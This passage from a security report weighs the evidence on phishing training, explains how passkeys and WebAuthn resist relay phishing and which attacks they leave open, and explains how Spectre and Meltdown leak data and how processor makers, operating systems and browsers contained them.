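Many earlier studies found larger benefits. Ho and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which trained volunteers became better at identifying phishing, and several studies in real organisations where fewer people clicked over time. A study of 7,089 organisations in Korea measured incidents, which matter more than clicks on simulated emails, and found fewer in organisations that spent more time on security training.

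Much of this evidence comes from studies with weak designs. Laboratory volunteers agreed to spend time on the training material, sometimes 15 minutes, whereas most hospital employees closed it within seconds. Two of the workplace studies had no genuine control group, so easier emails could explain the falling click rates. The Korean finding is a correlation, and organisations that spend more on training may also spend more on everything else. The results of randomised trials range from harm to a modest benefit, but none of the trials that Ho and colleagues review found the large protection that training companies tend to promise.

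There are commercial interests on both sides. Jason Hong and Lorrie Cranor, who co-wrote some of the early research on embedded training, also co-founded Wombat Security, which sold such training and was bought by Proofpoint in 2018. Proofpoint supplied the platform for the San Diego trial. It responded that the results were unsurprising from the perspective of learning science and offered advice on improving training. The advice may be good, but Proofpoint sells training and so has a reason to recommend improving it rather than reducing it.

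The San Diego study's funders included a University of California programme for reducing insurance losses, the National Science Foundation and Google. Google sells security keys, a form of the login hardware that the researchers suggest may be a better investment than training. But the university was already paying for training and had no obvious reason to want it to fail. In the first Swiss study, the company's head of security initiated the work and a specialist training company helped design the lesson. Some bias is still possible, but it is difficult to attribute the disappointing results to funding.

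Specialists still disagree about whether phishing training works. In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney (2026), two NIST researchers, describe the value of phishing simulations as a "hotly-debated topic". The dispute is easier to settle for the training organisations usually provide than for training in general. For example, individual lessons with a live instructor might work much better, but the San Diego trial did not test them and they would cost far more.

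### Many recipients, one click

Even a much better training programme would struggle against attackers who can write to many people. Suppose each recipient has the same independent probability *p* of clicking. The probability that one person does not click is 1 − *p*, so the probability that none of *n* people clicks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one click is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

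The table compares a click rate of 10% with one of 5%, as if training had halved it.

| Recipients | Chance of at least one click at 10% | Chance of at least one click at 5% |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 92.3% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 99.4% |

Halving the click rate halves the attacker's chance of success against one recipient, but hardly changes the chance that at least one of a hundred recipients will click. Training would have to reduce the click rate to about 0.7% to bring that chance down to 50%. For a thousand recipients, the rate would have to be about 0.07%, far below anything the San Diego trial recorded.

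Repeated attempts have a similar effect. In San Diego, just under 10% of employees clicked a phishing link in the first month, but 56% had done so at least once by the end of the eighth. Avoiding one email was therefore poor evidence that a person would avoid the next. The increase doesn't show that employees were getting worse, because a running total of everyone who had ever clicked could only rise.

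The formula is a simplification, because colleagues can warn each other and some people click much more often than others. It also covers only whether anyone clicks, not how many people do. If 100 people receive an email, halving the click rate might reduce the expected number of clicks from ten to five, which could mean fewer stolen passwords and less work afterwards. Training is therefore more valuable where each click adds to the damage than where a single stolen password gives an attacker everything. Where one password is enough, an organisation needs controls that still work after someone clicks, including logins that do not depend on the user spotting a fake site.

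### Early reports

Large numbers of employees also help the defender, because one alert employee can warn the whole organisation. In the first ETH study, the company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. Employees reported about 9% of the simulated phishing emails and kept reporting at a steady rate throughout the study's 15 months. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30 to 40% within half an hour.

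Lain and colleagues estimate that if an attacker sent a phishing email to 100 people in a company, between 8 and 25 would report it, with a high probability of one report in the first five minutes. "High" overstates the probability at the lower end of that range. At the study's average reporting rate, the formula above gives about a 61% chance of a report within five minutes and at least 94% within half an hour. Someone may well click before then, but the security team can still remove the email from other inboxes and reset the passwords of people who responded.

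Employees' reports were useful. About 68% were accurate, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. More than 21,000 people at the company had the reporting button, but automatic analysis handled most reports and left staff about 1.5 emails a day to examine. In the last five months of the experiment, the reports pointed to 252 real phishing campaigns, with 28,830 emails in total, that had passed the company's filters.

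This is the strongest argument for keeping employees involved, but it supports an easy reporting button and a quick response more directly than lessons in spotting fakes. The San Diego trial did not measure reporting. In the ETH study, employees who were told they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more, but people who were already good at spotting phishing were also more likely to receive that feedback. PCI DSS recommends measuring how many employees report phishing, which would be a better measure of an organisation's ability to respond than training attendance.

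## What did phishing-resistant login change, and what did it leave open?

Phishing-resistant login protects an account even when a fake site fools the user. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current standard for logging in to government systems, defines phishing resistance as a protocol's ability to keep login secrets from an impostor "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", the person logging in. Phishing-resistant login removes one of the main rewards of phishing, but people can still fall for messages that ask for something other than a login, such as a payment.

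### Why one-time codes fail

Many organisations first responded to stolen passwords with multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks for a second proof of identity. A common choice is a one-time code, which the user gets from a text message or an app and which soon expires. This stops an attacker who has only a password, but not one who runs a false site and relays what the victim types:

1. The victim enters a username and password on the false site.
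2. The attacker's software immediately enters them on the real site.
3. The real site asks for a code, so the false site asks the victim for one.
4. The victim types the code, and the attacker's software passes it on before it expires.
5. The real site logs the attacker in.

The real site receives the correct code before it expires, and nothing in the code shows where the victim typed it. Temoshok and colleagues therefore don't count any method that relies on typing in a code as phishing-resistant.

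Some services instead send a prompt to the user's phone, which the user accepts or declines. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) describes *push bombing*, in which an attacker who has the password triggers prompts until the user accepts one. Number matching counters this by making the user copy a number from the login screen into the app, because a user who isn't logging in has no number to copy. A false site can still show the victim the number from the attacker's login screen, so CISA recommends number matching only for organisations that can't yet adopt something stronger.

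### How a passkey login works

A passkey is a pair of matching cryptographic keys. The private key makes signatures and stays with the user, on a phone, a computer or a small device called a security key. The website keeps the public key, which can check those signatures but can't make them, so a thief who steals it can't use it to log in. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), or WebAuthn, sets out how browsers, websites and these devices work together. The first version became a web standard in March 2019 and the third in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains* (2026).

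Suppose a customer registers a passkey at example.com, where she may already have a password. The site sends a random number, called a challenge, and asks for a new credential. Her browser passes the request and the site's domain to her phone, and she approves it with a fingerprint or PIN. The phone creates a pair of keys, saves the private key under example.com, and returns the public key for the site to store.

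When she next logs in:

1. The site sends a new challenge, so an attacker cannot reuse an old response.
2. The browser adds the address of the page that made the request. It takes this from its own connection, so the page cannot supply a false address.
3. The phone looks for a private key filed under that domain and asks her to approve the login.
4. The phone signs a response that covers both the challenge and the address.
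5. The site checks the signature with the stored public key, and checks that the challenge and address are the ones it expects.

In simplified form, the phone computes:

```
signature = Sign(private key, domain + challenge + page address)
```

Now suppose she follows a phishing link to example-login.com, a perfect copy of the real site. The attacker can fetch a genuine challenge from example.com and pass it on, but the browser reports the address as example-login.com, and her phone has no key for that domain. If the page asks for the example.com key, the browser refuses because the page doesn't belong to that domain. The login fails at step 3, so the attacker has no signature to relay. Even if faulty software produced one, it would cover the wrong address and the real site would reject it at step 5. Changing the address afterwards would invalidate the signature.

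The customer no longer has to judge whether the site is genuine, and she has no code to give away. The design resembles the parameterised query in that the site's address reaches the phone separately from the page's content, so nothing the attacker writes on the page can change the address.

The protection depends on the browser and on the certificate system that verifies web addresses. Malicious software on the user's computer or an attacker with a fraudulent certificate for the real site's name may bypass it. Temoshok and colleagues consider *channel binding* more secure against fraudulent certificates because it ties the signature to one encrypted connection. Federal employees' smart cards use it. NIST accepts both designs as phishing-resistant, and both come close to a complete fix for the theft of login details through false sites.

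### From guidance to requirement

The US government made phishing-resistant login compulsory for its own staff in January 2022. OMB's *Federal Zero Trust Strategy* (2022), a White House budget office memorandum (M-22-09), gave agencies until the end of the 2024 fiscal year to meet its goals. For routine logins by staff, contractors and partners, agencies had to stop supporting text messages, one-time codes and push prompts. Public websites that already supported MFA only had to offer a phishing-resistant option within a year, because some people lack suitable devices.

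CISA's fact sheet followed in October 2022 and is advice for organisations generally. It ranks phishing-resistant methods first, then codes from apps or tokens and prompts with number matching, then prompts without number matching, and finally codes sent by text message or voice call. CISA suggests starting with valuable targets such as system administrators, since some older systems don't support phishing-resistant methods and an organisation may be unable to enrol everyone at once. If staff resist the change, CISA advises security managers to ask senior leaders to approve the risk of weaker MFA, which makes those leaders responsible for accepting the residual risk.

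Smart cards don't suit every job. The US Department of Agriculture has seasonal workers who can't receive the standard federal card, and laboratory staff whose cards would not survive decontamination, according to CISA's *Phishing-Resistant Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) Success Story*. The department adopted technology from the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that originally developed WebAuthn.

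NIST was slower to separate the two kinds of MFA. In comments on the previous edition of its guidelines, the FIDO Alliance complained that grouping them together misled organisations into thinking they were equally strong. The July 2025 edition distinguishes them more clearly across its three authentication assurance levels (AALs):

| Requirement | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of identity | One factor, such as a password | Two factors | Two factors, including a private key that cannot leave its device |
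| Phishing resistance | Not required | The service must offer it | Required |
| Longest session | 30 days, recommended | 24 hours, recommended | 12 hours, required |
| Longest period of inactivity | No requirement | 1 hour, recommended | 15 minutes, recommended |

A service can meet AAL2 while most of its users still log in by typing codes, so a customer can't judge from the level alone how well an account resists phishing. Federal agencies, however, must require phishing-resistant login for their staff. Passkeys that users can copy between devices through a cloud account qualify for AAL2 but not AAL3, because their private keys can leave the device.

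These requirements specify a property of the login itself, unlike the rules on awareness training, and a tester can check that property by trying to relay a login.

### Evidence that it works

The best-documented case is an attack on Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, in July 2022. Within a minute, at least 76 employees received text messages linking to cloudflare-okta.com, a copy of the company's login page. The attacker had registered the address less than 40 minutes earlier. The page asked for a one-time code as well as login details, and sent whatever employees typed to the attacker in real time.

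Cloudflare (2022) reported that three of the 76 employees targeted in a phishing attack entered their passwords. The attacker tried to log in with those passwords but failed because the company required a security key for every application. About 4% of the targeted employees were fooled, a lower rate than in most of the simulated campaigns described earlier, but if Cloudflare had relied on one-time codes, the attacker could have gained access to three accounts. Twilio was breached in a very similar attack at around the same time. The contrast suggests that security keys made the difference, though the companies may have differed in more than their login methods.

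Cloudflare wrote the account and sells some of the products it credits with helping. Its central claim is still credible because it found blocked logins in which the attacker had used the correct password. Cloudflare also says it has seen no successful phishing since it introduced the keys, and that Google has had the same experience with its own staff. These claims rest on what each company detected, with no comparison group, so they can't show how many attacks the keys prevented.

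The FIDO Alliance, which promotes passkeys, has broader evidence. Its 2026 index draws on 15 consumer services, and all eight that measured phishing reported fewer successful attacks after introducing passkeys, according to Biometric Update's *Passkeys move from availability to everyday use, FIDO Index finds* (2026). This is encouraging, but the article does not give the size of the reductions, and services with poor results may have been less likely to take part. In a separate FIDO survey, 32% of organisations that had begun introducing passkeys for staff reported fewer phishing incidents, according to Biometric Update's *Passkeys now pervasive but passwords persist in enterprise authentication* (2026). Many of these organisations may still have accepted passwords.

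Passkey adoption figures vary widely depending on what they count. FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* puts the number of passkeys in use at 5 billion. In its survey of 11,000 adults who regularly log in to online services, 75% had enabled a passkey on at least one account, but only 49% used passkeys most of the time or whenever possible. On the services in the 2026 index, passkeys accounted for an average of 36% of successful logins. The Alliance reported 26% a year earlier, though the group of services may have changed.

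Dashlane, a password manager, found lower passkey shares among its users in the year to June 2026: 28% of logins at Google, 18% at PayPal and 8% at eBay, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (2026). Google makes passkeys the default, so habit and older devices seem to slow adoption even when a service encourages the change.

Employers show a similar gap. In FIDO's workforce survey, 68% of organisations were deploying, piloting or rolling out passkeys. In another survey, by FIDO and the security company HID, only 13% had deployed them at scale, according to Biometric Update's *Passkey adoption stalls at scale despite strong interest, new study shows*.

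### Weaker ways into the same account

A passkey protects an account only if the service accepts nothing weaker. If the real site also accepts a password and a code, the false site can display a fake passkey error and ask for those instead. The victim never uses the passkey, so its address check never runs. OMB addressed this by telling agencies to drop the weaker methods for staff. Consumer services have been more reluctant, although Yahoo Japan's owner has set a deadline of spring 2027 for its users to adopt passkeys.

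People also lose phones and security keys, so a service needs a way to let them back in. An attacker can pose as a locked-out employee and ask the help desk to register a new device. OMB calls recovery a potential bypass and recommends checks that are hard to defeat, such as an in-person meeting or a live video call. Video is probably a weaker check now than in 2022, because software for imitating faces has improved.

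Attackers can also steal the session after the user logs in. At login, the site gives the browser a session token, usually in a cookie, which the browser sends with each later request so the user doesn't have to log in again. Malicious software on the user's computer can copy the cookie, and the attacker can use it elsewhere until the session ends. The passkey can't prevent this, because the site accepts the cookie without requiring another signature. Passkeys do stop a relay site from collecting the cookie, because the relayed login never succeeds.

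NIST's time limits shorten the period in which a stolen token works. OMB also requires agencies to consider at least one fact about the user's device when granting access, which may help them detect a stolen token being used on an unfamiliar computer. A stronger remedy ties the token to a key on the original device. A technology called Token Binding did this, but most major browser makers had withdrawn support by the time the FIDO Alliance commented on NIST's earlier guidelines.

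### Attacks that use the real site

NIST's definition of phishing resistance covers impostor sites. Several kinds of deception instead send the victim to the real site, where the passkey works as designed.

Device-code phishing abuses a login method for televisions and other devices without a convenient keyboard. Normally, the television shows a short code, which its owner enters on the real site using a phone. An attacker instead starts a login on their own device and sends the code to the victim with a plausible excuse, such as a meeting invitation. The victim visits the real site, logs in with a passkey and enters the code. The site then gives the attacker's device access to the victim's account. The passkey confirms the victim's identity and the site's address, but not who owns the device waiting for approval. Organisations that don't need this login method can turn it off.

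In consent phishing, the attacker creates an application that asks for access to the victim's email or files. The victim approves the request on a genuine permission page from a provider such as Microsoft or Google. The provider then gives the application its own access token, so the attacker never needs the victim's password or passkey. Replacing those credentials afterwards may not cancel the token. An employer can reduce the risk by requiring an administrator to approve new applications.

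Other attackers persuade the victim to run a command. They might use a web page that shows a fake error message or a fake check that the visitor is human, with instructions to paste some text into the computer's command window. The pasted command installs malicious software with the victim's privileges. A passkey can't prevent this because no login takes place. The phishing page used against Cloudflare would also have started a download after collecting the login code, and the download included software for controlling the victim's computer remotely. No employee got that far, so the attack did not test Cloudflare's claim that its security software would have blocked the installation, though the claim is plausible.

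Payment fraud can happen without a technical attack. Someone posing as a supplier writes to say that the supplier's bank details have changed, and an employee logs in to the company's real bank and pays the next invoice to the new account. A passkey doesn't prevent this, because the employee and the bank's site are both genuine and the passkey doesn't check whether the supplier really changed banks.

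### Controls where no protocol can decide

The NCSC's phishing guidance for organisations combines four layers of defence: making it harder for attackers to reach users, helping users identify and report suspicious messages, limiting the harm from messages that get through, and responding quickly to incidents. Passkeys mainly help with the third layer. User training is part of the second, and its modest results are a good reason not to rely on it alone.

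Cloudflare used several layers of defense at once. Employees began reporting the messages almost immediately, and within three minutes of the first one the security team had confirmed that company devices were blocking the false site. The team warned all staff six minutes later, and the hosting provider took the site down about half an hour after that. Automatic detection was too slow because the address was so new, and Cloudflare later decided to restrict access to any site whose address was less than a day old.

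Sender authentication helps with the first layer. A domain's owner can use SPF to list the servers allowed to send its email, and DKIM to add a signature that the receiving server can check. DMARC ties these checks to the sender's address that the user sees, and lets the owner specify how receiving servers should handle messages that fail. These standards make it much harder to send an email that appears to come from a supplier's exact domain. An attacker can still register a similar domain and set up all three correctly, or write from the supplier's hijacked account. The standards would not have helped Cloudflare, because that attack came by text message.

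For payments, an organisation can require a second person to approve any transfer to a new account. NIST's general catalogue of controls lists this as dual authorisation. If each approver would accept a false request 10% of the time, and their mistakes were independent, both would accept it only 1% of the time. But their mistakes are unlikely to be independent if both look at the same forged invoice. The second approver adds more protection by calling the supplier on a number the organisation already had, because the attacker doesn't control that number.

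An attacker who keeps trying may still get a false request approved, so a payment limit is useful as well. If the bank's software refuses to send more than £5,000 a day to new accounts, the company can't lose more than that in a day to this kind of fraud, however convincing the request. The limit also delays genuine large payments, so the company needs a way to make exceptions, and attackers will try to deceive the people who can approve those exceptions.

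## How were speculative-execution side channels contained?

The Spectre and Meltdown attacks of January 2018 let a program read secrets it wasn't allowed to access, even if the code that handled those secrets was correct. Nobody could recall the billions of affected processors, so chip makers and software developers restricted speculative execution where the slowdown was acceptable. Browser developers also stopped relying on checks inside a program to protect its data, and began moving secrets out of reach of untrusted code.

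### How Spectre reads a secret

A processor guesses ahead because it might otherwise sit idle for several hundred clock cycles, waiting for a value from main memory. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues (2018), in *Spectre Attacks*, showed how to turn a wrong guess into a leak. Their simplest variant attacks a bounds check, which stops a program from reading past the end of a list:

```
if (x < array1_size)
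    y = array2[array1[x] * 256];
```

The attacker chooses `x`. If `array1` has 16 entries, the check should block a request for the thousandth. The attack works like this:

1. The attacker runs the code several times with valid values of `x`, so the processor's branch predictor comes to expect that the check will pass.
2. The attacker clears `array1_size` and `array2` from the cache, the processor's small, fast memory. The attacker then supplies an `x` so large that `array1[x]` falls on a secret byte elsewhere in the victim's memory.
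3. While the processor waits for `array1_size`, it guesses that the check will pass. It reads the secret byte and uses it to choose which entry of `array2` to load.
4. The size arrives and the check fails, so the processor discards the work. `y` never receives a value, but the entry from `array2` stays in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 entries that the byte could have selected. One is much faster than the rest, and its position reveals the byte.

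If the secret byte is the letter K, which computers store as 75, the fast entry is number 75 × 256 = 19,200. The multiplication spaces the entries out so that each possible byte leaves its trace in a different part of the cache. The attacker then moves on to the next byte. (Step 5 assumes that the attacker can read `array2`. Other timing measurements work if not.)

Kocher and colleagues read about 10 kilobytes per second this way on a tablet. They also wrote a version in JavaScript, which web pages can run in a visitor's browser, and it read private data from the Chrome process running it. Spectre can reveal the victim's data but can't change it.

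A second variant exploits indirect jumps, where the program looks up its next destination as it runs. The attacker trains the predictor to send the victim program to a fragment of its own code that leaks data when run out of context. The processor later discards this work too, but a trace remains in the cache.

### Why Meltdown was easier to fix

Meltdown uses the same kind of cache trace but doesn't need to mistrain the processor's guesses. It attacks the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the whole machine. For speed, operating systems used to keep the kernel's memory within every program's address space, the set of addresses the program can refer to, and mark it off limits. Processors run instructions out of order when they can. On vulnerable Intel processors, a program could request kernel data and use it in a later instruction before the processor enforced the restriction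 and raised an error.

The kernel's memory usually included a map of most or all of the machine's physical memory, so an attacker could also read other programs' data. In *Meltdown*, Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) recovered passwords saved in Firefox. They read up to 503 kilobytes per second, with errors in 0.02% of the data. Their attack failed on the AMD and ARM processors they tried, but they couldn't rule out that a faster version would work.

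A software remedy for Meltdown already existed. KAISER, a change to the Linux kernel, was designed to stop a different attack, which located the kernel in memory. It removes nearly all of the kernel's memory from a program's address space while the program runs, which also leaves Meltdown with almost nothing to read. A few locations have to remain because of how the processors work. According to *Fallout* (2019), academia and industry agree that KAISER stops Meltdown if correctly implemented. Chip makers could also correct the permission check in new processors.

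The processor has no comparable rule to enforce against Spectre. In the bounds-check variant, the hardware allows the victim program to read the memory, and only the program's own `if` forbids it. The processor cannot distinguish an `if` that protects a secret from the millions that don't. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, therefore describes the Meltdown type as tractable and the Spectre type as far more resistant to countermeasures.

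KAISER did not end even the Meltdown type of attack. Researchers soon found other places inside the processor where data leaked before a check took effect, and the subtitle of *Store-to-Leak Forwarding* (2019) refers to leaks on "Meltdown-resistant CPUs". *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) classified the known attacks in a tree and identified six that others had overlooked, two of them related to Meltdown.

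### "Replace the CPU"

The first official advice came from the CERT Coordination Center, a team at Carnegie Mellon University sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security. In the original version of vulnerability note VU#584653, the team wrote, "Fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware," as quoted in VentureBeat's *Only way to fix Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities is to replace CPU* (2018). The team also told users in the note to install software updates, but said these would only mitigate the problem.

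CERT dropped the sentence about replacement a day later. An Intel spokeswoman told VentureBeat about the change and said CERT had corrected "some inaccuracies". CERT said only that it was not currently recommending replacement and that its understanding was still developing. VentureBeat suggested another possible reason, which was that nobody yet made a processor without the flaw.

The original sentence fairly described what a complete fix would need, at least for Meltdown, but it was useless as advice if customers had nothing better to buy. The current text of CERT Coordination Center's *CPU hardware vulnerable to side-channel attacks* (2018), last revised in January 2022, is more useful. It calls replacing processors in existing systems impractical, and suggests that organisations buying new systems consider how long the vulnerability will last and how much the patches will slow each processor.

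### Patches in the processor, kernel and compiler

Some of the processor's behaviour depends on microcode, internal instructions that the manufacturer can update. New microcode gave operating systems commands to restrict the predictor for indirect jumps. The kernel could then limit how much one program's training of the predictor affected other programs or the kernel itself. Microcode couldn't remove speculation without severely slowing the processor, and Kocher and colleagues called any fix in software or microcode a stop-gap.

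Compilers can also follow a check with a fence, an instruction that makes the processor wait for the check's result. Fences work against the bounds-check variant but lose the time that speculation was meant to save.

Masking slows programs less. The compiler adds arithmetic that changes an out-of-range `x` to zero, so a processor that guesses wrong reads a harmless entry instead of a secret. Masking has no effect when the program runs normally, so it is easy to remove by accident. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019) reports that while Google was adding such protections to V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, one engineer unintentionally removed some of them with an optimisation.

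Google engineers devised the *retpoline* to protect indirect jumps. It replaces each jump with a return instruction, which normally takes the program back to the code that called the current function. On many Intel processors, a separate predictor handles returns, and attackers could not mistrain it as easily.

None of this dealt with variant 4, which CERT Coordination Center's *CPU hardware utilizing speculative execution may be vulnerable to cache side-channel attacks* (2018) covered in May. A processor sometimes reads from a memory location before an earlier instruction has finished writing to it, because it guesses that the two instructions use different locations. If the guess is wrong, the processor briefly works with the old value. Mcilroy and colleagues had hoped to block variant 4 in V8, but wrote, "Variant 4 defeats everything we could think of." Intel and AMD supplied a hardware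 control but left it off by default.

### Coarser timers

Step 5 of the attack needs a clock, so browser developers reduced the precision of the clocks that web pages can use. They also disabled a feature that let two pieces of code share memory, because one could count continuously while the other used the count to measure time.

These changes slowed attackers but didn't stop them. Pages can recover precision from a coarse clock or measure time in other ways. An attacker can also repeat an operation until the timing difference is large enough to measure. For example, a clock that ticks every millisecond can't register a difference of 100 nanoseconds, but 10,000 repetitions add up to a full tick. Mcilroy and colleagues leaked more than 10 bytes per second from JavaScript with a low-resolution timer. They also proved, in a mathematical model of a processor, that an attacker can amplify a timing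 difference to any size.

### Keeping secrets out of the process

Programming languages such as JavaScript are supposed to stop code from reading data that doesn't belong to it, even when both are in the same process (a running program with its own memory). Besides reporting that their patches were incomplete, Mcilroy and colleagues built programs that bypassed this protection and could read any address in the process. They concluded that speculative attacks on current hardware "defeat all language-enforced confidentiality" and that no comprehensive software remedy was known.

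Chrome's developers therefore now assume that any code running in a process can read all the data in that process, and they use the boundary between processes to protect secrets.

Browsers at the time often put pages from several sites in one process. A malicious page could embed a frame from a visitor's bank, and the bank's data would then be in the same memory as the attacker's code. Site isolation limits each process to pages from one site. A more privileged part of the browser checks incoming data and withholds other sites' sensitive files from the process. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) report in *Site Isolation* that the change took almost 450,000 lines of code. Google had started the work before Spectre to defend against browser bugs, which helps explain how Chrome could turn it on for nearly all desktop users by July 2018.

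Chrome's Site Isolation has gaps. A "site" covers every address under one registered domain, so `mail.example.com` and `shop.example.com` can share a process. Chrome's developers accepted this because separating such addresses would have broken a feature used in up to 13.4% of page loads. Images and scripts from other sites can also enter a page's process, since the web has always let pages include them. On Android, Chrome at first isolated only sites where users enter passwords, according to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019).

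Safari lacked full isolation in 2023, so the iLeakage attack could make it open a chosen site in the attacker's process. Researchers used the attack to recover Gmail subject lines and an autofilled password.

Browsers can't always tell which files are private, so website operators have to help protect them. W3C's *Post-Spectre Web Development* (2021) summarises the new rule as "Your data must not unexpectedly enter an attacker's process." It advises developers to include headers, which are instructions to the browser, in what their servers send. For instance, a bank can mark a file of account details as available only to its own pages. If a malicious page tries to load the file as an image, the browser refuses to pass the data to that page's process. Other headers stop other sites from embedding a page in a frame or keeping a connection to its window.

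The W3C document is a first draft that its working group planned to publish as a note and did not expect to become a formal web standard. The draft acknowledges that a site remains exposed if its developers never add the headers, and it proposes making the safer settings the default. In the meantime, it suggests that developers who need a risky setting state it explicitly, so that browsers could change the default later without breaking their sites.

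### What protection cost and who could turn it off

Slowdowns varied greatly with the control and the workload. The V8 figures below come from Mcilroy and colleagues, who measured more controls than Chrome eventually shipped. The whole-system figures come from Behrens (2022), *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*.

| Control | Measured cost | Who controls it |
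|---|---|---|
| Fence at every branch in V8 | JavaScript benchmark slower by a factor of 2.8 | Browser developer |
| Retpolines in V8 | Slower by a factor of 1.52 | Browser developer |
| Masking of list positions in V8 | 10% slower | Browser developer |
| Wider masking, covering other checks in V8 | 19% slower | Browser developer |
| Linux protections, on work that uses the kernel heavily | Over 30% on older processors, under 3% on newer ones | Machine's administrator |
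| Protections affecting JavaScript in Firefox | About 20% on both older and newer processors | Browser developer and administrator |
| Site isolation in Chrome | 9–13% more memory; pages load less than 2.25% slower | Browser developer, with an opt-out for users |

The overhead fell from over 30% to under 3% mainly because newer processors have hardware fixes for several attacks, including Meltdown, and no longer need the patches that slowed older processors heavily. JavaScript's overhead hardly changed because it comes mostly from attacks to which new processors are still vulnerable. Behrens measured little overhead for programs that mostly compute within a single process, so many users would barely have noticed a slowdown.

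Linux administrators can turn off most of the optional protections with a single startup setting, `mitigations=off`. This may be reasonable on an isolated machine that runs only trusted code. It is much harder to justify on a cloud server that runs programs for competing customers, who can't change the setting or easily check it. Intel's *Guidance for System Administrators to Mitigate Transient Execution Side Channel Issues* tells administrators to find out whether a system is affected and assess the risk before choosing controls. It also states that Intel had received no reports of these attacks in the real world, but this is only weak evidence that none took place, since reading a secret through the cache leaves little trace in ordinary logs.

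Full protection was too expensive even for some large operators. The abstract of a talk at the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference, *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, says that completely protecting virtual machines from each other would require very frequent clearing of several internal buffers and pausing neighbouring processor cores. It calls the cost unacceptable in realistic scenarios. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a cloud provider may run many on one server.)

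The speaker proposed address space isolation, or ASI, which keeps sensitive data out of the kernel's address space until the kernel needs it. Behrens built WARD, an experimental operating system based on a similar principle. WARD assumes that speculation cannot leak memory missing from the current and previous address maps. It handles many requests with only one program's data within reach, and skips the costly protections for those requests. This eliminated up to half of the overhead on older processors. Like site isolation, both designs limit what a wrong guess can reveal instead of trying to prevent every one.

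### Attacks that got past the defences

Retpolines were a general defense against the indirect-jump variant for about four years. They rely on attackers being unable to mistrain the predictor for returns. Mcilroy and colleagues had warned in 2019 that this depended on the processor model. In July 2022, two researchers at ETH Zurich published Retbleed, which showed that some AMD and Intel processors also used the vulnerable predictor for returns, so an attacker could misdirect the return instruction that retpolines used for protection. The patches slowed the researchers' test systems by 14% on AMD and 39% on Intel.

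Another attack, Branch History Injection, bypassed hardware protections that Intel and ARM had added to newer processors. These protections stopped the processor from using predictions learned in ordinary programs when it ran the kernel, but a program could still influence which of the kernel's own predictions the processor chose. The first demonstration, in 2022, relied on a Linux feature that lets users load small programs into the kernel, so the initial response was to restrict that feature. In 2024, the Amsterdam research group behind that demonstration showed that the attack also worked without the feature.

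In 2023, Downfall exposed a Meltdown-type leak on several generations of Intel processors. The attack exploited an instruction that collects data from scattered memory locations, and it could reveal what another program had recently processed. Earlier protections did not stop it because they did not cover the internal buffer it used. Intel warned that its microcode fix could slow some workloads by up to 50%, and let administrators turn the fix off.

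Two attacks published in May 2025 undermined the separation between programs and the kernel. Branch Privilege Injection, also from ETH Zurich, exploited a slight delay in how Intel's predictors record their training. A program that switched to the kernel at the right moment could have its own training recorded as the kernel's. Intel corrected this with microcode, which slowed one generation of processors by up to 2.7%. Training Solo, from the Amsterdam group, caused the kernel to mistrain its own predictions, which even perfect separation between the program's predictions and the kernel's would not prevent.

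Four months later, ETH Zurich's VMScape showed that a malicious virtual machine on a cloud server could read secrets from the software that runs virtual machines on the host. Earlier defences protected the host's kernel but not this software, which runs beside the kernel as an ordinary program. Linux developers changed the kernel to clear the predictor before returning control to that program, which typically reduces performance by about 1%.

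These attacks also matter for site isolation, because its designers assume that the operating system keeps processes apart. Several of the attacks can read kernel memory and, through it, the memory of other processes. An attacker would still have to launch one from a web page, which is much harder than launching it from an ordinary program on the machine. Site isolation therefore limits what a page can easily reach, but it depends on others continuing to fix the layers below it.

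Not every new leak required a response. Red Hat's *Micro-operations (μop/uop) cache attacks* describes one that the company did not consider a practical concern because existing protections helped. According to Randal, the larger problem is that older mitigations remain the most popular despite their limited benefits and high overhead. If manufacturers keep adding a patch for each variant, she expects processors to get slower while remaining vulnerable to known and unknown attacks.

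### How much leakage is tolerable?

American security evaluators had faced a similar problem in the 1980s. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book, dealt with *covert channels*. In a covert channel, a program that can read secrets deliberately signals them to one that can't, for instance by filling and emptying a disk in a pattern the other can observe. A side channel leaks data without the victim's cooperation, but both can use the same shared hardware.

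The Orange Book required developers of systems seeking its higher ratings to search for covert channels and determine how much data each could carry, but not to eliminate every channel. Under its guidance, a rate above 100 bits per second was high, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. A rate below 1 bit per second was acceptable in most settings. Where possible, the system was also supposed to be able to record the use of any channel faster than 1 bit in ten seconds.

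Whether such limits protect a secret depends on its size, because the time to leak it is the number of bits divided by the rate. A 256-bit encryption key takes 256 seconds to leak at 1 bit per second. The table compares this with a one-megabyte document (8 million bits) and assumes that the attacker knows where the data is and makes no errors.

| Channel | Rate | 256-bit key | One-megabyte document |
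|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meltdown, fastest test | 503 kilobytes/s | 0.06 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
| Spectre, bounds-check variant | 10 kilobytes/s | 3.2 milliseconds | 100 seconds |
| Spectre from JavaScript, coarse timer | 10 bytes/s | 3.2 seconds | 28 hours |
| Orange Book, "high" | 100 bits/s | 2.6 seconds | 22 hours |
| Orange Book, usually acceptable | 1 bit/s | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 93 days |
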